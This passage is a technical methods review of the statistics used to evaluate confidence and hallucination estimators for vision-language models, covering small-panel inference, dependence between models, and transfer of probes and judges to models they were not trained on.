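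Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, define it as having more data points than genuine replicates and analysing all the data points as independent. If a researcher gives a drug to one pregnant mouse and measures ten pups, the experiment has ten data points but only one genuine replicate. The mistake is common even where the rules are clear. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parents and measured offspring. Only 22% replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

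The claim determines what counts as an independent observation. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* gives the example of measuring one mouse four times, and argues that treating the measurements as independent can produce false positives if the experiment is about more than that mouse. Similarly, a company that uses only Qwen3-VL-8B can treat each question as an observation, because it wants to know about future questions to the same model, but for a claim about VLMs in general, the panel provides only five observations, one for each model.

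Khanmohammadi and colleagues first applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and relative sizes of paired differences, to 25 pairs, one for each model and seed. If all 25 differences are positive, this test gives a two-sided p-value of $2/2^{25}$, or about 0.00000006. With five differences, all positive, it gives 0.0625. They acknowledge that the seeds for one model share the same frozen weights and test questions, so the independent unit is the model. They therefore added a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole models. Its p-values for AUROC were still below 0.001 for all four trained rivals.

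### The average lead and the lead on a sixth model

The published AUROCs give these leads for BICR, in points:

| BICR minus | DeepSeek-VL2 | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-NeXT | InternVL3.5 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(I Know) | 2.62 | 2.95 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| InternalInspector | 1.80 | 0.54 | 7.07 | 7.08 | 2.41 | 3.78 |
| SAPLMA | 3.97 | 5.92 | 6.47 | 10.97 | 1.11 | 5.69 |
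| CCPS | 10.17 | 35.21 | 6.05 | 18.17 | 8.07 | 15.53 |

P(I Know) is the most informative method to compare with BICR. Both probes take the same hidden state as input, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave them the same hyperparameter search, so the difference in their results comes from how they were trained.

With $s_d$ as the standard deviation of the five differences, a 95% confidence interval for the average lead and a 95% prediction interval for the lead on one more model are:

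$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar d \pm t\,s_d\sqrt{1+\frac1m}$$

For five models, $t$ is 2.776. Both formulas assume that the five models are a random sample and that the differences follow a normal distribution.

| BICR minus | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for a sixth model | p (t-test) | p (published bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(I Know) | 0.80 to 3.31 | −1.0 to 5.1 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
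| InternalInspector | −0.05 to 7.61 | −5.6 to 13.2 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| SAPLMA | 1.19 to 10.19 | −5.3 to 16.7 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| CCPS | 0.73 to 30.34 | −20.7 to 51.8 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

The prediction interval comes from random-effects meta-analysis, which combines studies whose true effects differ. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true effect of a similar new study in 95% of cases (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). Here, the new study is a new VLM. BICR probably ranks answers better than P(I Know) on average, but the interval for a sixth model includes negative values. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 7% chance that P(I Know) would do better than BICR on that model, and about a 16% chance that InternalInspector would.

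Testing more models narrows the interval for the average lead proportionally far more than the interval for one more model. If a hundred models had the same mean and spread as the five in the comparison with P(I Know), the interval for the average would shrink to 1.86 to 2.26, while the interval for one more model would still run from 0.04 to 4.07. A team about to adopt a new VLM needs the second interval, because even a precisely known average can be a poor guide to the lead on its own model.

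Small panels also make it easy to overstate precision. *Random effects meta‐analysis* describes earlier work in which the conventional confidence interval for an average effect was falsely precise. Using the normal distribution's multiplier, 1.96, instead of 2.776 could produce the same problem here. The average lead over InternalInspector would then have an interval of 1.08 to 6.48, which excludes zero. Even the larger multiplier may be too small. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to data that come in groups, describes that multiplier as often not nearly conservative enough for regressions with few groups.

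The results also depend on the choice of questions. About 71% of the test questions come from GQA and POPE, so those two datasets dominate the pooled AUROC. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave all seven datasets equal weight, BICR and P(I Know) no longer differed significantly in AUROC (p = 0.615), even in a test on the 25 pairs, which overstates the evidence.

### Why the bootstrap p-values are so small

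The cluster bootstrap draws five models from the panel with replacement and averages BICR's leads on them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. Their p-values are consistent with counting how often the average changes sign. When BICR leads on all five models, every draw has a positive average, so the p-value is zero however much the leads vary. Leads of 0.01 on four models and 20 on the fifth would give the same p-value as a lead of 4 on all five.

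Their results fit this explanation. They compared BICR with four rivals on four metrics, and in 11 of the 16 comparisons the differences on all five models have the same sign. All 11 have p-values below 0.001, even though one includes a difference of only 0.03 points. One other comparison, the Brier score against SAPLMA, also has a p-value below 0.001. BICR does worse in that comparison only on Gemma-3, by 0.14 points, and the average changes sign only if a draw selects Gemma-3 all five times, which has a probability of 1 in 3,125. Repeating the procedure 10,000 times cannot add information, because only 126 different combinations of five models are possible.

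Testing whether two estimators are equally good requires knowing how much the average difference between them would vary if they were. As *Cluster-Robust Inference* explains, resampling whole groups does not make the estimators equally good in the resampled data, so the test has to measure each resampled average from the observed average instead of from zero. The test also divides each distance by a standard error.

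InternalInspector's observed average lead of 3.78 is 2.74 standard errors from zero. Of the 3,125 equally likely draws, 275 have an average at least that many standard errors from 3.78, so the corrected p-value is about 0.09. Each of these 275 draws comes entirely from the three models with small leads or entirely from the two with large leads.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, describe a test designed for a small number of groups. Applied to the panel, it works like this:

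1. Compute the difference between the two estimators on each model.
2. List every way of assigning plus or minus signs to the differences. Five models give 32 patterns.
3. Compute the average for each pattern.
4. Take the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

If neither estimator is better and the differences vary symmetrically around zero, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. When all five differences are positive, only two of the 32 possible sign patterns, all plus and all minus, give an average as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is then 2/32, or 0.0625, the smallest this test can give with five models. It is the same for all four rivals, whether the average lead is 2 points or 16. With six models the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. Cai and colleagues note that a test at the 10% level needs at least five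 groups (here, models) and a test at the 5% level needs at least six.

Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, found the same limit in the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of each group's residuals. Five groups allow only 16 different p-values, the smallest being 1/16. Webb proposed multiplying each group's residuals by one of six random weights instead of one of two, which raises the number of possible resamples from 32 to 7,776. This produces finer p-values, though the data still come from five groups.

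The t-test gives a p-value of 0.01 for P(I Know) because it also uses the sizes of the differences, but it assumes they are normally distributed, and five numbers are too few to check that assumption. The evidence for BICR's average lead over P(I Know) is therefore moderate, and stronger than the evidence for its larger average lead over InternalInspector.

### How many independent models a panel is worth

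These calculations treat the five models as independent, but several share an encoder or backbone lineage. If an estimator's results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ on every model and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the average over $m$ models has the variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$. An average over $m_{\text{eff}}$ independent models would have the variance $\sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives:

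$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With an average correlation between models of $\rho = 0.3$, five models count as $5/2.2$, or about 2.3, independent models. Adding a sixth that is just as closely related to the others raises this only to 2.4, and adding more such models can never raise it above about 3.3. A model from a new lineage adds more because it lowers the average correlation.

Correlation also makes results look more consistent across the panel than they would across unrelated models, because related models differ less from one another. Correcting for both effects at $\rho = 0.3$ widens the interval for BICR's average lead over P(I Know) from [0.80, 3.31] to [−0.2, 4.3]. The corrected interval reaches zero at $\rho = 0.25$.

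Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for confidence estimators on VLMs, but several studies measured how often different language models make mistakes on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent models.

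In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on 15 open-weight language models to judge whether statements were true. These probes are the closest match to those in the VLM panel. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With another kind, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. Choosing models from different families therefore reduces the correlation between their errors but does not eliminate it.

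Other studies measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. When a vision-language version of Llama and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the newest models may be less independent than a panel of older ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

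Correlations between 0.26 and 0.52 would make five models equivalent to between 2.5 and 1.6 independent ones, but this is only a rough guide. The studies measured whether two models get the same questions wrong, whereas the formula depends on whether an estimator that does unusually well on one model also does so on the other. These can differ. For example, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 have related backbones, but BICR leads InternalInspector by 0.54 points on the first and 7.08 on the second. Most of the studies also tested models on text alone.

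The correlation $\rho$ cannot be estimated from the five leads alone, because an influence shared by all five models would raise or lower every lead together, changing the average but not the spread. Estimating it would require results for many estimators on many models, to see whether models from the same lineage deviate from the average in the same direction.

### Models are picked, not sampled

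All the intervals are calculated as if the panel were a random sample from some population of VLMs, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the models for their variety. There is no complete list of VLMs to sample from, and even a random sample of this year's models would not represent next year's.

Choosing varied models may make the intervals wider than a random sample would. But the panel leaves out some kinds of VLM, such as closed models, so it may also miss variation that would widen them. The prediction interval is best understood as a range for a sixth model that the same researchers might have picked for the same reasons.

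Even if the models were sampled at random, five successes would be weak evidence of generality. An estimator that beats its rival on a share $q$ of all VLMs would win on all five randomly chosen ones with probability $q^5$. For $q = 0.55$ this is about 5%, so five wins out of five barely rule out a share below 55%. Showing with the same confidence that the estimator wins on at least 90% of VLMs would take 29 wins in a row.

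Failures on a few models support broader conclusions than successes do, because a failure on one VLM is enough to refute the claim that an estimator works on all of them. The individual questions are the right observations for establishing such a failure. CCPS's below-chance result on Qwen3-VL would be equally strong evidence against its published settings if Qwen3-VL were the only model in the study.

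The intervals are still useful for limiting claims. If the interval for a sixth model includes values where the estimator does worse than its competitor, even on the generous assumption that the model resembles the five tested, the results cannot support a claim that the estimator is always better.

### What to report instead

The full list of results by model is the most useful thing a study can report without assuming anything about how the models were sampled, because an average can hide a failure. Prompt Ensembles, which averages token probabilities over reworded questions, had an average AUROC of 60.0, above the 50 expected from guessing. But its results ranged from 73.5 on DeepSeek-VL2 to 43.4 on InternVL3.5, where it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

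When a paper tests too many models to list in the main text, it should report the worst result and the spread alongside the average. For example, a fair summary would be that BICR ranked answers better than P(I Know) on all five models, by 0.5 to 3.0 points, with the smallest lead on Gemma-3. This is more useful than a p-value to a reader with a new model.

A researcher can also recompute the average leaving out one model family at a time. Gorbett and colleagues did so when comparing the errors that pairs of models share. Their 498 combinations of dataset and model pair came from only 15 models, so they resampled whole models to calculate their main intervals and checked that the difference between probes and text outputs remained whichever family they left out. In one comparison, the difference stayed between 3.7 and 4.8 percentage points.

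Doing the same for BICR's average lead gives:

| Lineage left out | Models left | Lead over P(I Know) | Lead over InternalInspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.06 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3 backbone | 3 | 1.57 | 3.76 |
| Llama backbone | 4 | 2.17 | 2.96 |
| Gemma 3 backbone | 4 | 2.45 | 4.12 |
| DeepSeekMoE backbone | 4 | 1.92 | 4.28 |
| CLIP-derived encoder | 3 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| SigLIP-type encoder | 2 | 2.12 | 7.08 |

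The lead over P(I Know) never falls below 1.5 points, so it does not depend on any one lineage in the panel. The lead over InternalInspector is much less stable, averaging 7.1 points on the two models with CLIP-derived encoders (LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5) and 1.6 points on the other three.

This pattern could be a coincidence. Five models form ten pairs, so even if encoders made no difference, the two CLIP-derived models would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest leads. Those two models also have the same hidden width and number of layers, which determine the shape of InternalInspector's input array. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also kept InternalInspector's published configuration while tuning BICR separately for each model. Tuning InternalInspector on LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 would show whether the large leads come from its settings. If the leads remained, testing both estimators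 on VLMs that differ only in their encoder would show whether the encoder causes them.

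## Using a trained estimator on a model it has not seen

In frozen transfer, an estimator trained on some models has to work on another model without any correctness labels from it. This is the strictest of the three claims about generality. Success depends mainly on the estimator's inputs. Estimators that use only the new model's answers often work nearly as well as before, but those that use its hidden states tend to fail unless the states are first translated.

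### Why equal width is not enough

The probes that Deng and colleagues trained on one 8B text-only model fell close to chance on two others with hidden states of the same width. All three models answered questions from the same seven benchmarks, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the fall.

This happens because the models use different coordinates. Suppose someone shuffled the order of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states and rearranged every weight matrix to match. The shuffled model would produce the same text with the same probabilities, but a probe trained on the original would multiply its weights by the wrong numbers.

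The effect is severe because the space has so many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so they are almost at right angles. If hidden states varied equally in all directions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on its own model would score about 0.51 using a direction that far from the original.

The models' hidden states also differ in more than their coordinates. For five pairs of models, Deng and colleagues took 5,000 questions with each model's answers, found the ten examples most similar to each one in each model's hidden states, and counted how many of the ten the two models had in common. Shuffling or rotating the coordinates would not change which examples are most similar, so two models that differed only in coordinates would match completely. The overlap was between 3% and 11%, compared with 0.2% by chance. Part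 of the mismatch probably arises because each model wrote its own answers.

### CHORD's remedy for text-only models

CHORD, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, relies on relations between hidden states. In a simple trial version, the relation between tokens $t$ and $t'$ is the distance between their hidden states, reduced when the tokens are far apart in the text:

$$R(t,t') = e^{-|t-t'|/\tau}\,\lVert h_t - h_{t'}\rVert$$

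A small network trained on the average of the hidden states, weighted by these relations, had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on an unseen model, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for a network trained on raw states. Adding relations between layers and between blocks of hidden dimensions raised the AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.73. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored about 0.75.

The full method learns the relations. It pads all hidden states to a common width, cuts them into blocks, and treats each combination of layer, token and block as a node in a graph. A network with attention between the nodes then produces one score. During training, CHORD repeatedly sets aside one source model and favours updates that also help on that model.

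Deng and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. They trained on two families and tested on the third:

| Method | Average AUROC on the unseen family |
|---|---|
| Four ordinary probes | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| CHORD without attention between nodes | 0.71 |
| InterrogateLLM (best training-free method) | 0.72 |
| CHORD without setting models aside | 0.73 |
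| CHORD | 0.80 |

CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, though its lead was small on programming problems (0.73 against 0.69). Removing either of its two main components lowers its performance to about that of a method that requires no training.

The reason CHORD transfers is less clear. A rotation does not change the distance between two whole hidden states, but CHORD also feeds the blocks themselves into its network, and their contents depend on the arbitrary order of dimensions. Nothing in the design makes the network insensitive to that order. Training on several models, each with its own order, may make the network less dependent on any one order. A simple way to check this would be to shuffle the dimensions of a test model and see whether CHORD's score changes.

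A separate experiment confirms that the ordinary probes failed because of the new model. When Deng and colleagues kept the model the same, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, the ordinary probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and CHORD scored 0.78. The researchers did not change the model and the benchmark at the same time.

An older approach does not use hidden states. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) put each question to a language model several times, with changes such as paraphrasing or reordering its sentences. They counted the distinct meanings among the answers, measured how much the wording overlapped, and trained a logistic regression on these measurements. They report that a regression trained on one language model also works on others for the same dataset. The measurements need no translation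 between models, because a count such as three different meanings in five answers describes the same behaviour in any model.

### Translating hidden states between VLMs

The closest VLM counterpart is the HalluWord benchmark, in which six VLMs answer the same 1,500 questions about images. Shi and colleagues kept the answers as the VLMs wrote them, 87,471 words in all. Two AI models, GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.0, independently labelled each word as hallucinated or not. They agreed completely on 83% of the answers, and people reviewed the disagreements.

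Their method for reusing a probe, OmniProbe, learns a translation from one VLM's hidden states to another's:

1. Train a probe on labelled answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, after compressing its hidden states from 4,096 numbers to 256, and freeze it.
2. Collect unlabelled answers from the new VLM and run them through LLaVA with the same images and questions. Every word $w$ now has a hidden state $u_w$ in the new VLM and a compressed state $z_w$ in LLaVA.
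3. Fit a linear map $W$ from the first to the second by ridge regression, where $\mu_t$ and $\mu_s$ are the average states of the new VLM and LLaVA:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \sum_w \bigl\lVert W(u_w-\mu_t)-(z_w-\mu_s)\bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

4. For each new answer, translate the VLM's own hidden states with $W^*(h-\mu_t)+\mu_s$ and give them to the frozen probe, using the threshold chosen on LLaVA.

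The $\lambda$ term penalises large weights so that the map does not fit noise. LLaVA is needed only to fit the map, and the new VLM needs no hallucination labels.

The table compares OmniProbe with a probe of the same kind trained on each VLM's own labels. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged words that are hallucinated. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Hallucinated words | F1, own probe | F1, OmniProbe | Average precision, own probe | Average precision, OmniProbe | AUROC, own probe | AUROC, OmniProbe |
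|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (source) | 15.6 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.0 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4 | 54.1 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 36.0 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.7 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 54.2 | 46.5 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.1 | – | 47.8 | – | 48.7 | – | 91.1 |

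On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2, the translated probe is almost as good as one trained on the model itself. On GLM, its F1 is 12 points lower. The threshold, which was chosen on LLaVA, explains part of that gap. LLaVA hallucinates more than twice as many words as GLM, so the threshold is probably too low for GLM. OmniProbe's F1 and recall on GLM imply that it flags 13.6% of the words and that only 31% of those are hallucinated, while GLM's own probe flags 7.7%, of which 49% are hallucinated.

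A better threshold would recover some of GLM's loss but not all of it. Neither AUROC nor average precision depends on a threshold, and although the AUROCs differ by only about one point, average precision falls by ten. AUROC is less sensitive here because about 94% of GLM's words are correct. A few correct words with very high scores can make the list of flagged words much less precise while changing the order of only a small share of the pairs of correct and incorrect words that AUROC compares.

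OmniProbe's F1 on Qwen3.5-4B is 47.8. The table has no figure for the model's own probe because Shi and colleagues kept that model's labels out of their main comparison.

GLM is also a VLM example of the equal-width problem. Its hidden states have the same width as LLaVA's, so Shi and colleagues could use it to test ComnHallu, an earlier method that aligns the main directions of variation in two models without matching individual words. ComnHallu had an AUROC of 51.6, compared with 89.9 for ridge regression on matched words.

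The result does not depend on using LLaVA as the source. Shi and colleagues used each VLM in turn as the source, and the average F1 on the other five ranged from 49.1 to 53.9. LLaVA had the lowest average, but the comparison slightly disadvantages LLaVA because its hallucinations are the easiest to find and every other source has it as a target.

The translation needs little data. On another dataset, HalLoc-Instruct, 100 unlabelled answers gave an average F1 of 78.5, 5,000 gave 84.8 and all 80,667 gave 85.2. All six VLMs were given the same supplied answers in that test, which probably made the translation easier than if each model had generated its own.

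### Letting another model read the answer

OmniProbe's second step already requires LLaVA to read the new VLM's answers, so a simpler method could apply the LLaVA probe directly to LLaVA's own hidden states as it reads them, with no translation. Comparing the two methods would show whether the loss on GLM comes from the linear map or from LLaVA's inability to judge GLM's answers.

Experiments on text-only models have used this arrangement, and their results seem to contradict those of Deng and colleagues. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. It trained one probe on each of five models from four families, together with small adjustments to the model's weights, and tested each probe on answers from the other four models. The AUROC was typically 0.02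 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model.

The two findings are compatible because the probes received different inputs. Deng and colleagues applied a Llama probe to Qwen's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues ran Qwen's text through Llama and applied the probe to Llama's hidden states, so the probe's inputs came from the model it was trained on. This method requires an extra pass through Llama for every answer.

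Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better, and that every probe did better on text from smaller models. They suggest that text from a large model may contain correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned. Probes on larger models may also have done better because they had more trainable parameters.

A reader does not always have to be larger than the model it reads, however. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucination in Mistral-7B's answers. The best classifier on the hidden states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had an average precision of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best one on Mistral's own states and 0.005 for guessing. This is weak evidence, since the test set had only 57 such tokens and two of the five kinds of classifier did better on Mistral's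 own states. The classifiers were also trained on labelled answers from Mistral, so this is not frozen transfer.

### OmniDetect: a VLM as the reader

Shi and colleagues tested the same idea on VLMs. Their estimator, OmniDetect, uses Qwen3.8-27B to process the image, the question and another VLM's answer, and gives each word a probability of being hallucinated. They trained it first on labelled answers from five VLMs, then to match the scores of a copy that was also given the reference answer. They tested it with one threshold for all models, including Qwen3.5-4B, which contributed no training answers.

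| Reader | F1, average over the five training VLMs | F1, Qwen3.5-4B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without this training | 57.6 | 52.4 | 5.2 |
| OmniDetect | 70.1 | 64.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 69.4 | 63.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 70.5 | 65.8 | 4.7 |

OmniDetect's lower score on Qwen3.5-4B looks like the cost of an unseen model, but readers with no training on any of the six VLMs' answers show almost the same difference. Qwen3.5-4B's hallucinations are therefore probably just harder to find, and OmniDetect loses little by not having trained on them. (GPT-6.1-sol helped to produce the labels, which may raise its scores.)

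OmniDetect is much more accurate than OmniProbe on this model (64.5 versus 47.8), but it needs a 27B model to check a 4B model's answers. OmniProbe adds only a linear map and a small probe to a computation the VLM has already done.

### One judge trained on the records of eight models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) obtained the strongest frozen-transfer result for text-only models. They collected eight language models' answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether each answer was correct. The fine-tuned model receives the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

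They then tested it on new questions answered by two models that were not among the eight:

| Source of the confidence score | Phi-3-mini, AUROC | Phi-3-mini, ECE | Qwen3-32B, AUROC | Qwen3-32B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model itself, P(True) | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on that model's answers | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

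The general judge performed as well as or better than one trained on the target model. It also had about eight times as many training answers, so the result does not show that an answer from another model is as useful for training as one from the target. But a team that already has labelled answers from several models may gain little by labelling answers from the next one.

The judge's ranking and probabilities both transferred to new models, whereas Pinocchio's probabilities had an ECE of at least 0.21 on new models. Changing the dataset harmed the judge's calibration more than changing the model did. On TriviaQA, its AUROC matched that of a judge trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trained judge. Recalibrating the first judge with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

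Further tests suggest that the judge relies heavily on its own knowledge. Giving it the chosen option as well as the question raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Such a judge should become less useful when the answering model has knowledge that the judge lacks.

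### Does a model know more about its own errors?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that language models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own errors, meaning information in their hidden states that no other model could obtain. Such knowledge would always put an outside model at a disadvantage when judging their answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge each other's answers and their own. Qwen was better at judging both sets of answers, probably because it knows more of the correct ones.

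To remove that advantage, they repeated the test with only the question, so each model had to predict whether an answer would be correct before seeing it. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. However, Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so a rule that always predicted success would have done just as well as either model.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests can hide privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of the three text-only models it studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's.

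The probes were trained on all the questions, using hidden states from either the answering model or another model, and then tested only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On mathematics, the answering model's own states gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions, they raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, even when the outside models included one with 32 billion parameters. This advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network.

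This is evidence of privileged knowledge for factual recall, but the advantage is small. The best outside probes scored only about 0.48 to 0.56 on these questions, so the models' own probes were not much better than chance either. The test also exaggerates the advantage because its questions were chosen for the models' disagreement. An outside probe partly detects whether its own model will succeed, which helps when the models agree but misleads it when they disagree. On the full set of factual questions, an outside probe did about as well as the model's own probe for two of the three models.

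All of these experiments used text-only models. A VLM might have more private information, since its errors can come from how its own encoder processed the image. HalluWord's comparison of OmniDetect with the VLMs' own probes cannot settle this, because OmniDetect is far larger than the models it reads. But the same test could be run on HalluWord's shared questions, with a reader of similar size and only the questions on which one VLM hallucinated and the other did not.

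### What frozen transfer adds to refitting

A probe that is retrained for each model can succeed by using a different cue in each one. BICR's success after separate training on five VLMs shows that all five contain usable information about correctness, but not that they represent it in the same way. A frozen estimator keeps the same weights, so its success on a new model is evidence that the same relationship between input and correctness holds there too.

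Whether this success is evidence of internal similarity between models depends on the estimator's input. CHORD and OmniProbe read the new model's hidden states, so their results are evidence that different models represent errors in related ways. OmniDetect and the judge built by Xiao and colleagues do not use hidden states. Their results show that different models make errors another model can recognise, which is useful but would hold even if the models had nothing in common internally.

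A method that fails at frozen transfer can still be useful, but a team will need labelled answers from the new model to train it. The ordinary probes that fell to chance on an unseen family in CHORD's experiments worked well on the models they were trained on. GLM's own probe had a higher F1 than the translated one because it wrongly flagged far fewer correct words, but it used nearly 14,000 labelled answers for training and validation.

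A team with a new model can decide whether to label more answers for refitting by first labelling a few hundred. It can refit the estimator on some of these and use the rest to compare the refitted version with the frozen one and with a baseline that needs no training, such as semantic entropy. If the frozen estimator matches the refitted one and both beat the baseline, more labels are probably unnecessary. If only the refitted one beats the baseline, labelling more answers is worthwhile. If neither does, the refitted version may have had too few labels, so the team should check whether its score is still rising as labels are added before giving up on the method.

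## Whether an estimator exploits a shortcut that all the models share

Testing an estimator on many models cannot expose a shortcut that works on all of them. An estimator could succeed on every VLM by recognising hard questions, the dataset a question came from or the format of the answer, without detecting whether the model used the image. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so such an estimator would transfer very well to new architectures.

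Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and a VLM gets 90% of them right, while it gets only 50% of the hard ones right. An estimator that gives every easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every hard one 0.5 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.74, although it has no information about any particular answer. For comparison, BICR's average AUROC on the five-model panel is 0.79.

A difficulty score is useful as long as future questions resemble the test questions, but it cannot help when the problem is in the image. If the kitchen photograph came out black, a score based on the question "how many cups are on the table?" would not change. VLMs often miss such problems too. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which mammograms were missing or replaced with unrelated or blank images, so the right choice was "none of the above".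 MedGemma, a medical VLM, kept choosing a diagnostic category with about 95% confidence. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar problem with everyday objects. When the picture contained a different object from the one in the question, Qwen3-VL-8B still identified the object in the question as present 34% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did so 63% of the time.

### The image-swap test

Khanmohammadi and colleagues designed BICR to give lower confidence to answers that do not depend on the image, and they tested this by swapping images. They ran each VLM twice on every test question, once with the real image and once with a random one from the training data. If the most probable first token of the answer was the same both times, they called the answer image-invariant. They also picked out the image-invariant answers that were wrong even though the model gave the first token a probability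 above 0.8.

| Model | Image-invariant | Image-invariant and confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.4% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 51.4% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.9% | 13.8% |

The paper calls DeepSeek-VL2 the model most sensitive to the swap and Gemma-3 the least, but the figures show the reverse, because DeepSeek-VL2 kept its first token most often.

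An unchanged first token is weak evidence that a model ignored the image. For half of POPE's questions, the right answer is "no" because the object is not in the picture. A random photograph seldom contains the object either, so a model that examined both images would usually say "no" both times. These "no" questions make up about 15% of the test set. Long answers, such as InternVL3.5's, can also start with the same token, such as "The", while everything after it changes. *Seeing without Looking* notes that a prediction can stay the same even when the model's internal support for it has weakened substantially.

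### BICR's lead on image-invariant answers

On the image-invariant answers, BICR had a significantly lower (better) Brier score than the other estimator in 31 of 35 comparisons (seven estimators on five models). All four exceptions were on Gemma-3, where three other trained probes scored significantly better than BICR. Fifteen of the comparisons were with prompt-based estimators, which were poorly calibrated across the whole benchmark. BICR scored significantly better in 16 of the 20 comparisons with trained probes.

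Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that BICR's calibration advantage is concentrated on these answers. If so, its lead should be larger there than on the test set as a whole. These are the average leads in Brier score over the five models:

| BICR's lead over | All answers | Image-invariant answers |
|---|---|---|
| P(I Know) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| InternalInspector | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| SAPLMA | 0.029 | 0.026 |
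| CCPS | 0.087 | 0.051 |

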